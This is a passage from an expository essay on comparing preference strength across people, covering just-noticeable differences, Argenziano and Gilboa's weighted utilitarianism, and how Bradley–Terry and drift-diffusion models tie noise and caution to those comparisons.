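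Neither rule measures whose preference is stronger, because the utilities in the table would be the same if Ben hardly cared which dessert he got. Normalisation may still be a fair way to divide influence between people when nobody knows how much each of them cares.

### Just-noticeable differences as a common unit

A unit based on perception at least comes from something the observer can measure. A just-noticeable difference is the smallest improvement that a person can reliably detect, usually in 75% of trials. The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce gave the example of sugar in coffee. A person cannot tell a cup with one more grain from a cup without it, but she can taste the difference when there are enough extra grains. Her preferences therefore have a threshold δ, and she prefers x to y only if

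u(x) − u(y) > δ

In 1881, Francis Edgeworth proposed "just perceivable increments of pleasure" as a unit that is equal for everyone. Under this assumption, the observer can compare two people's preferences by counting how many of these increments, or thresholds, lie between two options. If Ana prefers the first option by two thresholds and Ben prefers the second by one, the observer could say that Ana's preference is twice as strong.

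Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, derive a sum of utilities from this idea. Their main condition concerns changes that affect only one person. The planner must prefer such a change exactly when that person does, and must treat it as negligible when she cannot notice it. A change of one threshold for Ana is therefore on the edge of what matters to the planner, and so is a change of one threshold for Ben. The two must count equally. Over options that are whole numbers of thresholds apart, the planner ranks by

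u₁/δ₁ + u₂/δ₂ + … + uₙ/δₙ

so a person with a smaller threshold gets a larger weight. No one has to compare people's levels of well-being, and the sum itself follows from the condition.

The result often agrees with common moral judgements. A starving person notices an extra dollar a day, but someone who already spends $500 a day probably does not. A disabled driver may notice every extra 100 metres from the car park, which supports reserving a nearby space. But the same reasoning gives the better of two bottles of wine to a connoisseur, who can detect many differences between them, and the worse one to someone who cannot. Argenziano and Gilboa agree that this seems unfair, but reply that the second person may learn to appreciate good wine by drinking it, so a planner who counts future thresholds might give her some now. That reply does not help someone who will never learn to tell the wines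 apart but greatly enjoys drinking both.

Setting everyone's noise to the same size is a version of Edgeworth's proposal. In the Bradley–Terry model, a person picks the better option 75% of the time when the gap in utility is

ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

in units of her own noise. This number is the same for everyone. If the observer adds up Bradley–Terry utilities without rescaling them, each person's just-noticeable difference therefore gets the same weight. A stricter threshold of 90% would raise the number to 2.20 for everyone and leave the relative weights unchanged. Argenziano and Gilboa call this principle "one person, one jnd", and they acknowledge that it is an assumption about how people's thresholds compare.

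The assumption fails if two people's noise differs for reasons unrelated to how much they care, for example because one person's tastes change more from day to day. Whitfill and Slocum's example of spelling mistakes and medical advice raises the same problem.

In the drift-diffusion model, just-noticeable differences also depend on caution. When the noise is 1, the log-odds of choosing the better option are 2bv, where b is the boundary and v is the drift, so a more cautious person, whose boundary is higher, can detect smaller differences. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a drift of 1 towards their favourite platter, but Ana's boundary is 1 and Ben's is 2. Their log-odds are 2 and 4, so Ana's platters are 1.8 just-noticeable differences apart and Ben's are 3.6. Counting just-noticeable differences makes Ben's preference look twice as strong as Ana's, although their drifts are equal. If the canteen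 hurried Ben until his boundary fell to 1, his count would halve, even though he would like the platters as much as before.
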